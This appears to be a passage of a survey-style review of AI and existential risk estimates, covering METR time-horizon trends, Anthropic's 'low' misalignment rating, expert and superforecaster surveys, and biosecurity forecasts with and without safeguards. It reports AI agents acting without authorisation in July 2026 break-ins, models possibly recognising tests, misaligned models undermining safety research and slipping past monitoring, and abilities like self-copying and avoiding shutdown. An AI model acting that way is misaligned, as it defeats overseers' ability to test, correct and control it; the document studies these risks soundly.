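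The curve is steep partly because tasks are measured by how long they take people. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the early progress less impressive than it looks, but it explains little of the growth since 2025. Nearly all of that growth is above 30 minutes, where difficulty rises steadily with task length.

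A more serious criticism is that test tasks are tidier than real ones. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. The length of real research tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. These data come from actual work, which is what matters for most forecasts. But a cyberattack is closer to METR's tests than to a messy research project, since an intruder knows at once whether an attempt has worked. The agents in July were good at this kind of task.

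METR has also looked at whether AI is speeding up its own development, with access to Anthropic's internal data from August to October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but thought the measure might exaggerate real progress because it covers tasks that are easy to check. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders mostly have to take the result on trust.

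### Anthropic's "low" rating

Developers now publish their own judgements of how dangerous their models' misalignment is. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". The card came after the July break-ins, so Anthropic evidently thinks a model can act without authorisation and still be unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

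Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases the rating on three claims. The models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act in secret, the faults Anthropic knows about would do little harm, and a severe, unnoticed fault affecting everything a model does is very unlikely. Anthropic expects its safeguards to catch most of the rest. But it considers them only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model did have such a severe, unnoticed fault, so the rating depends mostly on no such fault existing.

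A model's awareness of being tested most weakens the claim that it has no hidden fault, because much of the evidence for that claim comes from its behaviour in tests. Anthropic acknowledges, as one limit of its argument, the possibility that its models recognise tests more often than it thinks. It also acknowledges that dangerous abilities or tendencies might appear suddenly in larger models. Anthropic's risk rating covers particular models under present safeguards, so it doesn't contradict estimates like Carlsmith's of what might happen by 2070.

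METR reviewed this part of the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it but did neither. According to thezvi, METR questioned the method but agreed that the risk was low. Anthropic kept the rating for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi tentatively agreed with the rating but thought Anthropic was wrong to deny that the model was greatly accelerating the company's research.

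Anthropic was more guarded when addressing investors. In its October filing, Anthropic says that misaligned models could undermine the safety research they help with, and that its monitoring does not cover every use and may miss subtle misbehaviour. Wijk and colleagues encountered this weakness when they had to rely on one of the models under investigation to read the evidence. The weakness is therefore real, even though companies list every risk they can think of in such filings to protect themselves from lawsuits.

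## Surveys and forecasts of extinction risk

Most estimates of the risk of extinction over the coming decades come from asking people how likely they think it is. Researchers have asked conference participants, AI scientists, and forecasters who debated the question for months with money at stake. The median estimates for AI range from 0.38% to 10%, partly because the surveys reached different groups and counted different outcomes.

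### The main estimates

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the third of four such surveys since 2016, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers about the future of their field. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 of them estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026, as Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports.

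The other main source is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. The table also includes Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 Oxford conference survey.

| Survey | Date asked | Who answered | Outcome | By when | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom | 2008 | Conference participants | Extinction by an engineered pandemic | 2100 | 2% |
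| Tournament | June–October 2022 | Experts (80 took part) | Extinction by any cause | 2100 | 6% |
| Tournament | June–October 2022 | AI experts | Extinction by AI | 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament | June–October 2022 | Superforecasters (89 took part) | Extinction by any cause | 2100 | 1% |
| Tournament | June–October 2022 | Superforecasters | Extinction by AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI Impacts | October 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by AI | No date | 5% |
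| AI Impacts | December 2024 | AI researchers (1,580 in the whole survey) | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by AI | No date | 10% |

The AI Impacts question has no deadline, and it includes futures in which people survive but are disempowered. The same person could therefore answer it with a higher probability than the tournament's question about extinction by 2100. The AI Impacts question is also closer to what Ord means by an existential catastrophe.

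The median doubled between the two AI Impacts surveys, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a small share of respondents change their answers. The 2022 survey shows that such a jump may mean little. One group of respondents gave a median of 5% for a catastrophe from AI of any kind, while a different group gave a median of 10% for one caused by a failure to control AI, which is only part of the same risk.

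Both means are far above the medians because a minority gave very high answers. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that in a December 2024 survey, apparently the AI Impacts one, a quarter of researchers answered 1% or less and another quarter answered 25% or more. Because researchers disagree this much, "AI researchers put the risk at 10%" describes their views poorly.

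AI Impacts sent the latest survey to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading venues, and about 10% replied. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the figures are too high. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* shows how strong this kind of selection can be. Before a Harvard event on existential risk from AI, attendees gave a median of about 50% on a nearly identical question. Selection should affect a survey sent to a whole profession much less than a talk that people choose to attend, but the views of the roughly 90% who didn't reply are unknown.

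Portfolio adds that the survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less. Respondents also answered a year and a half before the attack on Hugging Face, so the survey cannot reflect their reactions to it.

The wording of a question can affect survey results as much as the choice of respondents. In the same survey, the median researcher expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but did not expect every occupation to be automatable until 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports a larger gap, of more than 69 years, in the previous survey. A change of wording that can move a date by half a century could easily move a risk estimate from 5% to 10%.

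### How the tournament worked

The 89 superforecasters in the tournament had forecast accurately on questions that resolve within about two years. The organisers recruited the 80 experts from research groups, university departments and organisations that work on existential risk. Extinction meant a world population below 5,000, and a catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

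Participants first made forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons. They then joined teams, where they tried to persuade one another and wrote a shared summary of the strongest arguments for the team's median, for a higher number and for a lower one. The published medians come from the final stage, after this discussion.

It was difficult to pay participants for accuracy, because no one could be paid after human extinction. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had already warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to such risks. The organisers therefore paid bonuses to participants who gave persuasive reasons and predicted other people's forecasts well. Rewarding people for predicting others' forecasts is known as reciprocal scoring. It relies on the idea that careful people tend to approach the truth, so the best way to predict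 their answers is to think carefully too.

The method has worked as well as ordinary scoring for forecasts about Covid-19 policies. But forecasters have much less evidence about extinction, and the method could reward them for guessing which number is fashionable. The tournament's published medians may also become the starting point for later forecasts.

In *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that experts gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100, and superforecasters gave 9%. People who gave a high estimate for one risk tended to give high estimates for the others. Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk, which might reflect better judgement or only that their views were closer to the typical participant's.

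### Biology ranked last

These are the medians for extinction by 2100 from each man-made danger in the tournament.

| Cause | Superforecasters | Experts on that danger |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 1% |

Both groups ranked AI as the greatest risk, as Ord did. But superforecasters thought nuclear war was about seven times as likely as an engineered pathogen to cause extinction, while Ord rated engineered pandemics more than thirty times as dangerous as nuclear war. The superforecasters' figure for nuclear war is close to Ord's, but their figures are about 26 times lower for AI and over 300 times lower for engineered pathogens. Ord's estimates also cover disasters that leave survivors, but this alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap on engineered pathogens.

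Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that every group in the tournament, including each group of experts, rated biological risk below both AI and nuclear risk. The table makes this clear for superforecasters but not for experts, because biology specialists put biological risk at 1%, above the 0.55% that experts gave for nuclear war. The experts' ranking therefore seems to depend on whose answers are counted.

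Many forecasters thought, as Olvera does, that biological weapons have little strategic value. Most teams expected technology to make dangerous pathogens easier to create, but they disagreed about how hard it would be to make one deadly and contagious enough, and about whether anyone would use it successfully.

The biological estimates are the least reliable part of the tournament. The organisers feared that debating how a pathogen could wipe out humanity would produce dangerous ideas, so they asked about this only in surveys before and after the tournament, with no written reasons. Fourteen biology specialists answered the first survey and only seven answered the second. Between surveys, the superforecasters' estimate for extinction by an engineered pathogen fell about tenfold, while the specialists' estimate rose slightly.

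The specialists' answers are also hard to reconcile with each other. They gave a 3% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, compared with the superforecasters' 0.8%. But their median forecast for the number of biological attacks killing more than 100,000 people by 2050 was zero, while the superforecasters' answers added up to about 0.19. Some specialists may have expected the danger to come after 2050. Williams suggests that they may not have connected their overall estimate with particular routes to such a catastrophe, or may have had other routes in mind, such as an AI that releases a pathogen itself.

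### Why the two sides did not converge

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that neither specialists nor superforecasters materially changed the other side's views in four months of discussion. Several participants blamed the format. One recalled spending 90 minutes on a single early forecast, then waiting more than a week for comments from mostly anonymous teammates. More than half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

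About 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a leading danger. The experts who signed up may therefore have been more worried than other people in their fields.

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with a better format. Eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, worked with eleven experts who were concerned about AI. They read, wrote and held video calls for eight weeks, and the median sceptic put in 80 hours. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

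| | Sceptics | Concerned experts |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that beats humans at over 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Date when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

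Both groups thought powerful AI was very likely this century, but they disagreed about what would follow and how quickly. The last row is broader than the first two, covering large falls in population and very low well-being as well as extinction. The sceptics also thought AI was dangerous, but they spread the danger over many centuries, while the concerned experts expected most of it before 2100.

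The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned experts started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived, and put more trust in arguments with several steps. One reader of the study thought this difference was unavoidable, because anyone who predicts a break with history needs a theory to explain it. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong. He thought such an argument probably isn't strong enough if it fails to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records.

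That reply would be stronger if the sceptics had a good record on this kind of question, but nobody has one. It also applies less well to observed evidence. The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds more than theory would. One of the most informative questions the two groups found was whether METR or a similar body would conclude by 2030 that AI had abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown.

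Answering even that question would close only about 5% of the gap on average, or roughly one percentage point out of twenty. The change could be larger if the answer turns out to be yes. The July 2026 attack is closer to the evidence the sceptics asked for than anything available in 2023, though the agents stayed on machines that their developers or victims could shut off.

### What the forecasters got wrong by 2025

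In *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute checked the forecasts on the 38 tournament questions, out of 172, that already had answers. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
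| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and green technology, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it actually cost $7.50. Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that the current trend would continue.

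Forecasters' accuracy on these questions had almost no connection with how worried they were about extinction, so their track records give little basis for choosing between 0.38% and 3%.

Faster progress may mean that the low estimates of risk are too low, because the sceptics in the 2023 study expected centuries to pass before AI became the main force in the world. If that date is much closer than they thought, more of the harm they expected over a thousand years could happen before 2100. But test scores and mathematics medals measure only what AI can do, so they are no reason to stop doubting that capable AI will seek power or that it could kill everyone.

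### Figures from people inside AI

Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger publicly put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%, after his former colleague, the researcher Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction. This is a much stronger claim than Ord's 10%, which covers a century and includes futures with survivors. A constant 10% risk per decade would add up to about 65% over a century, although Hubinger may not expect the risk to stay the same.

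Hinton told the BBC that a 10% risk within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate" (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, 2026), but added that nobody knows how to estimate it. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a date (*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, 2026). The researcher Paul Christiano gave no number, but he now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026).

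Some of these people have seen systems and test results that the public has not, so they are worth listening to. But newspapers don't run headlines about researchers who put the risk at one in a thousand, so a handful of public estimates reveals little about what the typical insider thinks. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced AI. This suggests that concern is widespread, though people can favour that for very different levels of risk.

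### What language models answer

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question in November. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% among the human researchers surveyed in 2023. Almost all the models named loss of control as the most likely cause.

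The models' 241 answers are not independent evidence for the researchers' latest median. The models were trained on much of the same text, which probably includes this question and published answers to it, so asking another hundred models would mostly draw on the same sources. Of the models' explanations, 18% mentioned experts, surveys, forecasters or similar sources. Developers also train models in how to talk about AI, which could make their answers more alike.

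Two of the results are harder to explain as copying. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Models that reasoned for longer gave the same best guess but a higher worst case. Kauk raises the possibility that capable models know something about their own abilities, but says the data do not show this. These models might instead have absorbed more writing by people worried about the risk. A better test would be to train a model without published estimates and then ask it the same question.

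### Percentages and odds

The form of a question can greatly change people's answers. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal cites the tournament's survey of 912 college graduates. When asked for a percentage, they gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance of human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up survey, participants read examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then filled in the missing number in "1 in X". Their median estimate was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

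At least one of those answers must be very wrong. People were probably influenced by the numbers around them, a bias called anchoring. Examples of freak accidents suggest tiny odds, while percentages bring to mind numbers between 1 and 99. It's not clear which form produces more accurate answers.

A member of the Forecasting Research Institute's staff thought that the experts and superforecasters were less vulnerable to this effect than the public, since most experts already had views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but even if the effect were a thousand times weaker, it would still change an estimate by a factor of several hundred. The organisers had not tested either group for it.

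titotal also describes a mistake that looks like modesty. Suppose someone who knows nothing about volcanoes has to estimate the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone within fifty years. He feels that 99% confidence in safety would be arrogant, so he answers 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, roughly 700 times lower. A person can know very little about an event and still have good reason to think it extremely unlikely.

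### Whether any method supports the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only by pointing to similar past cases, a reliable theory or a record of good judgement. Insurers can use data from millions of past car accidents. Astronomers have counted thousands of small asteroid impacts and can use physics to work out how often large ones should occur. Narayanan and Kapoor think there are no comparable cases or theory of this kind for extinction by AI, which leaves only the forecasters' judgement.

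They then argue that nobody can check this judgement. A forecaster who knows the true probability of every event but never answers below 1% would put a one-in-a-million danger at one in a hundred. That overstates the danger by a factor of 10,000, but it barely affects the forecaster's score because such events almost never happen. Reliably telling this forecaster from a better one who always gives the true probability would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

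Narayanan and Kapoor also see reasons why forecasters might overestimate the risk. People often go into AI because they believe it will change the world, and then spend their careers among others who believe the same. Some scoring rules impose an unlimited penalty for assigning zero probability to an event that then happens, which encourages forecasters to err on the high side. Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using forecasts to restrict AI, though not to forecasting as research, and would prefer policies that do some good whether the risk is large or small.

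One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, let alone that restrictions would increase the danger, as the two also claim. They answer that people who want to limit others' freedom have to justify it first. That is a reasonable political principle, but it is not evidence about how dangerous AI is.

Narayanan and Kapoor's example of the two forecasters shows that someone could exaggerate rare dangers without anyone noticing, but not that forecasters of AI risk have done so. On the AI questions that people have been able to check, the tournament's forecasters made the opposite error and expected too little progress. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest on precision. No known method can show that the right figure is 3% rather than 0.3%, so a policy that makes sense at only one of those numbers is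 poorly justified.

### Whether ranking inflates the top danger

In June 2026 titotal published a simulation of the optimizer's curse, another problem for anyone who ranks dangers by uncertain estimates. The danger at the top of such a list is likely to be one that somebody has overestimated, just as the company that wins the bidding for an oil field of unknown value is usually the one that overestimated it most.

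The simulation gives each of 100 imaginary threats a true probability of ending humanity. Most of these probabilities are tiny, starting at 1 in 10 million, and threats ten times as likely to end humanity are ten times as rare. A researcher then estimates each probability with a random error, usually within a factor of 100 in either direction. The highest estimate is typically about 1 in 100 when that threat's true probability is nearer 1 in a million, and the median overestimate is about 60,000-fold.

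That number depends heavily on the assumptions. With 10 threats instead of 100, the overestimate falls to about a thousandfold, and with 1,000 it rises to about a millionfold. The size of the researcher's errors matters even more. Ord thinks his estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of three. If errors were typically that small and the rest of the simulation stayed the same, the top threat would look only about three times as dangerous as it is.

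The assumption about true probabilities is harder to defend. If they follow the pattern in the simulation, the chance that any of the 100 threats exceeds 1% is about 1 in 1,000, so an estimate of 5% is almost certain to be wrong before anyone has looked at the evidence. titotal chose the pattern because deaths in wars, earthquakes and terrorist attacks roughly follow it, but admits that this is a weak reason to apply it to the probability of extinction. If every threat on the list instead had at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction, nobody could overestimate one by more than a factor of 1,000, because no probability can exceed 100%.

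In another version of the simulation, half the threats are well understood and half are speculative. The top speculative threat typically looks 175 times as dangerous as the top well-understood one, but the well-understood threat is actually about four times as dangerous as the speculative one. Ord rated AI 100 times as dangerous as nuclear war. Someone who accepts this version of the simulation and thinks the risk from AI is much harder to estimate than the risk from nuclear war could reasonably conclude that nuclear war is the greater danger.

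Ord, the tournament's experts and the superforecasters all put AI first, whereas random errors should put a different threat at the top of each list. titotal answers this objection by arguing that people in this field read and influence one another, so an early mistake could have spread to everyone. This is less likely for the superforecasters, who had far weaker ties to effective altruism, but they had also just spent months reading the experts' arguments.

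The effect can also be weaker when a forecaster makes the same error about every danger. A pessimist who exaggerates every danger by the same factor will still rank them correctly, even though the estimates are too high. There was some sign of this pattern in the tournament, where people who gave high estimates for AI also gave high estimates for other dangers. The simulation treats every error as independent, so it probably exaggerates how much ranking alone distorts the result.

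A careful forecaster can also correct for the problem by starting with the assumption that most proposed threats are very unlikely and revising it only as far as the evidence justifies. Some superforecasters may have done this without saying so. titotal found no explicit correction of this kind in published estimates of existential risk, although charity evaluators do make such corrections. One group cut its estimate of the benefits of treating intestinal worms by a factor of about eight because the estimate relied heavily on a single trial.

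Asking people about AI alone instead of a whole list of dangers does not avoid the optimizer's curse, the tendency to overestimate whichever option ranks highest, because researchers ask about AI rather than supervolcanoes on the basis of earlier rankings that put AI near the top. Evidence that arrives after the ranking is much less open to this objection. Ord ranked AI first in 2020, and later tests and incidents could have shown AI systems to be reliably obedient. Those results did not influence his ranking, so the optimizer's curse is no reason to discount them.

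## How the estimates change with and without safeguards

People who call a danger "unmanaged" may mean that effort to reduce it stays at its present level (business as usual), or that nobody takes any precautions at all. The second would be more dangerous, because present effort already includes locked laboratories, AI models that refuse some requests and DNA companies that check some of their orders. Forecasters usually give figures for business as usual, because a world without any precautions is hard to imagine.

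### Ord's figure for business as usual

Ord told Wiblin and colleagues in 2020 that his total of 1 in 6 is "not a business as usual estimate", because it allows for the response he expects to the dangers. He puts the risk for the century at about 1 in 3 if people carry on mostly ignoring the dangers while technology becomes more powerful. Ord agreed with Koehler that business as usual means continuing with roughly today's effort rather than doing nothing, so the 1 in 3 estimate also assumes some safeguards.

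He expected a response partly because he thought that, as AI and biotechnology matured, near misses would show people what these technologies could do out of control. That is plausible, but some dangers may give no such warning. For example, a misaligned AI system that behaved well until it could overcome human resistance would not produce a near miss.

An overall estimate therefore depends on how likely people are to respond as well as on how dangerous the technology is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk is 1 in 3 if people don't respond and 1 in 9 if they do. Someone who thinks people are 75% likely to respond would put the overall risk at 1 in 6, which is Ord's estimate. Someone who agrees about the danger of the technology but thinks people are only 25% likely to respond would put it at 28%.

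Ord admitted that business as usual is hard to define. Maintaining today's effort could mean spending the same amount of money each year, spending the same share of a growing economy, or continuing the present trend. The starting point also changes over time. In 2020 no government had an institute for testing advanced AI models, and several have one now. Those institutes are part of the response Ord hoped for, but a forecaster who assumed business as usual in 2026 would count them as present effort.

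An estimate can also change without any change in safeguards. In his 2024 talk, Ord distinguished two reasons for the fall in estimated climate risk: lower emissions had made the world safer, and new evidence on how temperature responds to emissions showed that the world had always been safer than previously thought. Only the fall due to lower emissions is evidence that precautions work.

### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

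The most direct comparison of risk with and without safeguards comes from biology. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. They answered between December 2024 and February 2025, according to TIME. They then gave new estimates assuming that AI had acquired particular abilities by early 2026 and, in some cases, that particular safeguards were in force.

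These are the median experts' answers. The last column shows the chance of at least one such epidemic in a century if the annual rate never changed.

| Assumption | Risk per year | Risk per century |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% | 26% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% | 78% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% | 72% |
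| The same, with safeguards on AI models and DNA orders | 0.4% | 33% |

The institute describes the generalist forecasters' results as similar. The 0.4% estimate should be compared with the 1.25% estimate, because the 1.5% comes from a different question. In the influenza scenario, AI added 0.95 percentage points to the estimated risk, and the safeguards removed 0.85 of those points, or nearly 90%.

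The safeguards in that scenario were demanding. AI companies would have to keep their most advanced models closed, so that nobody could download and alter them, and protect them against tricks that get round their refusals. Major economies would also have to require makers of synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. The forecast shows that experts have a lot of confidence in this combination, but nobody has tested the measures together. The forecast also doesn't show how much each measure contributes, so it gives little idea of the risk if a government required DNA screening but let companies release their best models openly.

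The figures for a century are calculated by assuming that the annual rate stays constant. At 0.3% a year, the chance of getting through 100 years without an epidemic is 0.997^100, or 74%, which leaves a 26% chance of at least one. But the institute asked only about 2028, and few people would expect the rate to stay the same for a century while both biotechnology and the defences against it improve.

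Both rates are for epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people, not for extinction. A toll of 100,000 is about one person in 82,000, and Covid-19 passed it within a few months. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's power law allows a rough estimate of the risk of extinction. It implies that about 1 in 220 attacks that kill more than 100,000 people would kill more than five billion, and they assumed that a tenth of those would lead to extinction. A rate of 0.3% a year would then mean a risk of extinction of about 1 in 7,500 per century, and 1.5% would mean about 1 in 1,500. The power law is very unreliable on this scale, and the epidemics in the survey include accidents as well as attacks. Still, even the higher risk is fifty times lower than Ord's 1 in 30.

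### When the condition came true

The survey also does not prove that better AI would cause the increase from 0.3% to 1.5%. The experts were reporting what they would believe if AI passed a certain test. If AI had passed it by early 2026, it would have progressed faster than they expected, so part of the increase may reflect other AI abilities. Asking people whether a piece of news would change their minds also implies that it should.

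Within months, in April 2025, the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 already matched a top team of virologists on the test, which most of the experts had not expected before 2030. TIME reported the two results together under the headline that today's AI could make pandemics five times more likely. If the experts had correctly predicted how they would react to such a result, their estimate should have risen to about 1.5%.

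A later survey is hard to reconcile with the idea that an AI passing a written test makes an epidemic five times as likely. Some time after August 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about the same danger in 2028. Its question was slightly broader, also counting outbreaks that did a trillion dollars of damage. The o3 result was public by then, but the median answer was still 0.3%. The comparison is imperfect because the panels differed and AI companies had strengthened their safeguards in the meantime.

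The second panel also learned the results of Active Site's laboratory trial, in which AI gave novices no significant advantage. Of the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial most accurately, ten of them superforecasters, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. This is a fall of Ord's second kind, since nobody had added a safeguard and the forecasters had only learned that AI was less helpful in the laboratory than they had thought.

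Evidence that beginners can do the work would worry this panel much more. When the institute asked the panel to imagine a repeat of the trial in which half the novices completed the core tasks, its median rose to 1.3%. The first panel had given 1.25% on the assumption that half of non-experts could make influenza virus. The tasks are different, so the close match is partly luck, but both panels evidently think that widespread practical skill would raise the risk about fourfold. The second panel did not expect such skill soon, predicting that 7% of novices with AI would succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. However, forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, including on the virology test.

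People disagree far more about the baseline than about the effect of AI or safeguards. In the second survey, a quarter of the forecasters put the annual risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, a gap of at least a factor of 200. By comparison, the abilities in the first survey raised the median by a factor of five, and the safeguards cut it by a factor of three. Two experts who agree about how much safeguards reduce the risk could therefore still disagree about whether the safeguards are worth the cost.

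### Righetti's model of a lone attacker

A survey doesn't show how its respondents reached their numbers. Luca Righetti tried to make the reasoning explicit in his report for GovAI, which covers epidemics started by one person or a very small group. He estimated six things:

- how many people there are at each level of scientific training
- what share of them could make a virus in a laboratory
- how many would be caught or stopped
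- what share would try in a given year
- how likely an attack is to grow into an epidemic
- how many people the epidemic would kill.

He did this first for present conditions and then for a future in which AI coaches people through both laboratory work and planning an attack. His estimates assume no new safeguards.

| | Present conditions | With AI coaching |
|---|---|---|
| Share of about 150,000 laboratory biologists with doctorates able to make a virus | 20% | 40% |
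| Share of about 20 million science and engineering graduates | 1% | 11% |
| Share of about 200 million other people | 0.1% | 1% |
| People who could engineer a virus | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of such an epidemic per year | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 | 14,000 |

Righetti ran a simulation that drew each input from a range of values, so multiplying the rounded figures in the table does not give the exact totals. He estimated the likely death toll of an epidemic at 2.5 million, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million.

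AI coaching makes the pool of capable people eleven times as large but the risk only seven times as high, because Righetti thinks the newcomers are less likely to attack. In his model, about 0.3 in a million of the trained biologists would attempt an attack in a given year. The rate for graduates is a tenth of that, though he assumes that AI would double it. These rates affect the result as much as any other input, and they are the hardest to check because hardly anyone has ever attempted such an attack.

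Righetti's 90% ranges for the annual risk are wide enough to overlap, running from 0.02% to 1.4% under present conditions and from 0.15% to 13% with AI coaching. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave lower central estimates, which rise from 0.1% to 0.6% with AI coaching. GovAI's online summary presents these lower figures as Righetti's own conclusion, so people may quote either set.

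The results look similar to the Forecasting Research Institute's, but the similarity is weaker confirmation than it seems. The institute helped run Righetti's survey of reviewers, and he used forecasting data as one of his inputs. His model also leaves out states and laboratory accidents, which both count towards the institute's 0.3%.

Righetti set two conditions for showing that AI had reached the more dangerous level. A randomised trial would have to find that AI enabled an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and a panel of experts would have to judge that AI could help produce satisfactory attack plans. Active Site's trial tested something close to the first condition, and the models of mid-2025 did not meet it. If AI could also help people find new dangerous viruses, Righetti's estimate would rise to 50,000 expected deaths a year.

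Such a model is useful mainly because it shows where each safeguard would act. Screening DNA orders stops some attackers. Training AI models to refuse dangerous requests reduces the number of people able to attack, while masks and clean air make an attack less likely to become an epidemic. Suppose that better screening stopped half the attackers who now get through, and better defences cut the chance that an attack causes an epidemic from 20% to 10%. The annual risk with AI coaching would fall from 1.0% to about 0.25%, not far above its present level, even if AI companies did nothing. These reductions are invented, and the calculation assumes that attackers who evade screening are no better than others at starting an epidemic. If they are better, as they might well be, the true benefit would be smaller.

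### An audience told to assume "unimpeded" development

Nobody has made an equally direct comparison for AI. The closest is a survey that told respondents to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". The physicist Greg Kestin and Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard event about that book in March 2026. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports the answers of 89 people who estimated, both before and after the event, the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment.

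The median estimate was 50% before the event and 70% after it. AI researchers who answered nearly the same question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. The two surveys differ in too many other ways to show that outside control cuts the risk from 50% to 5%.

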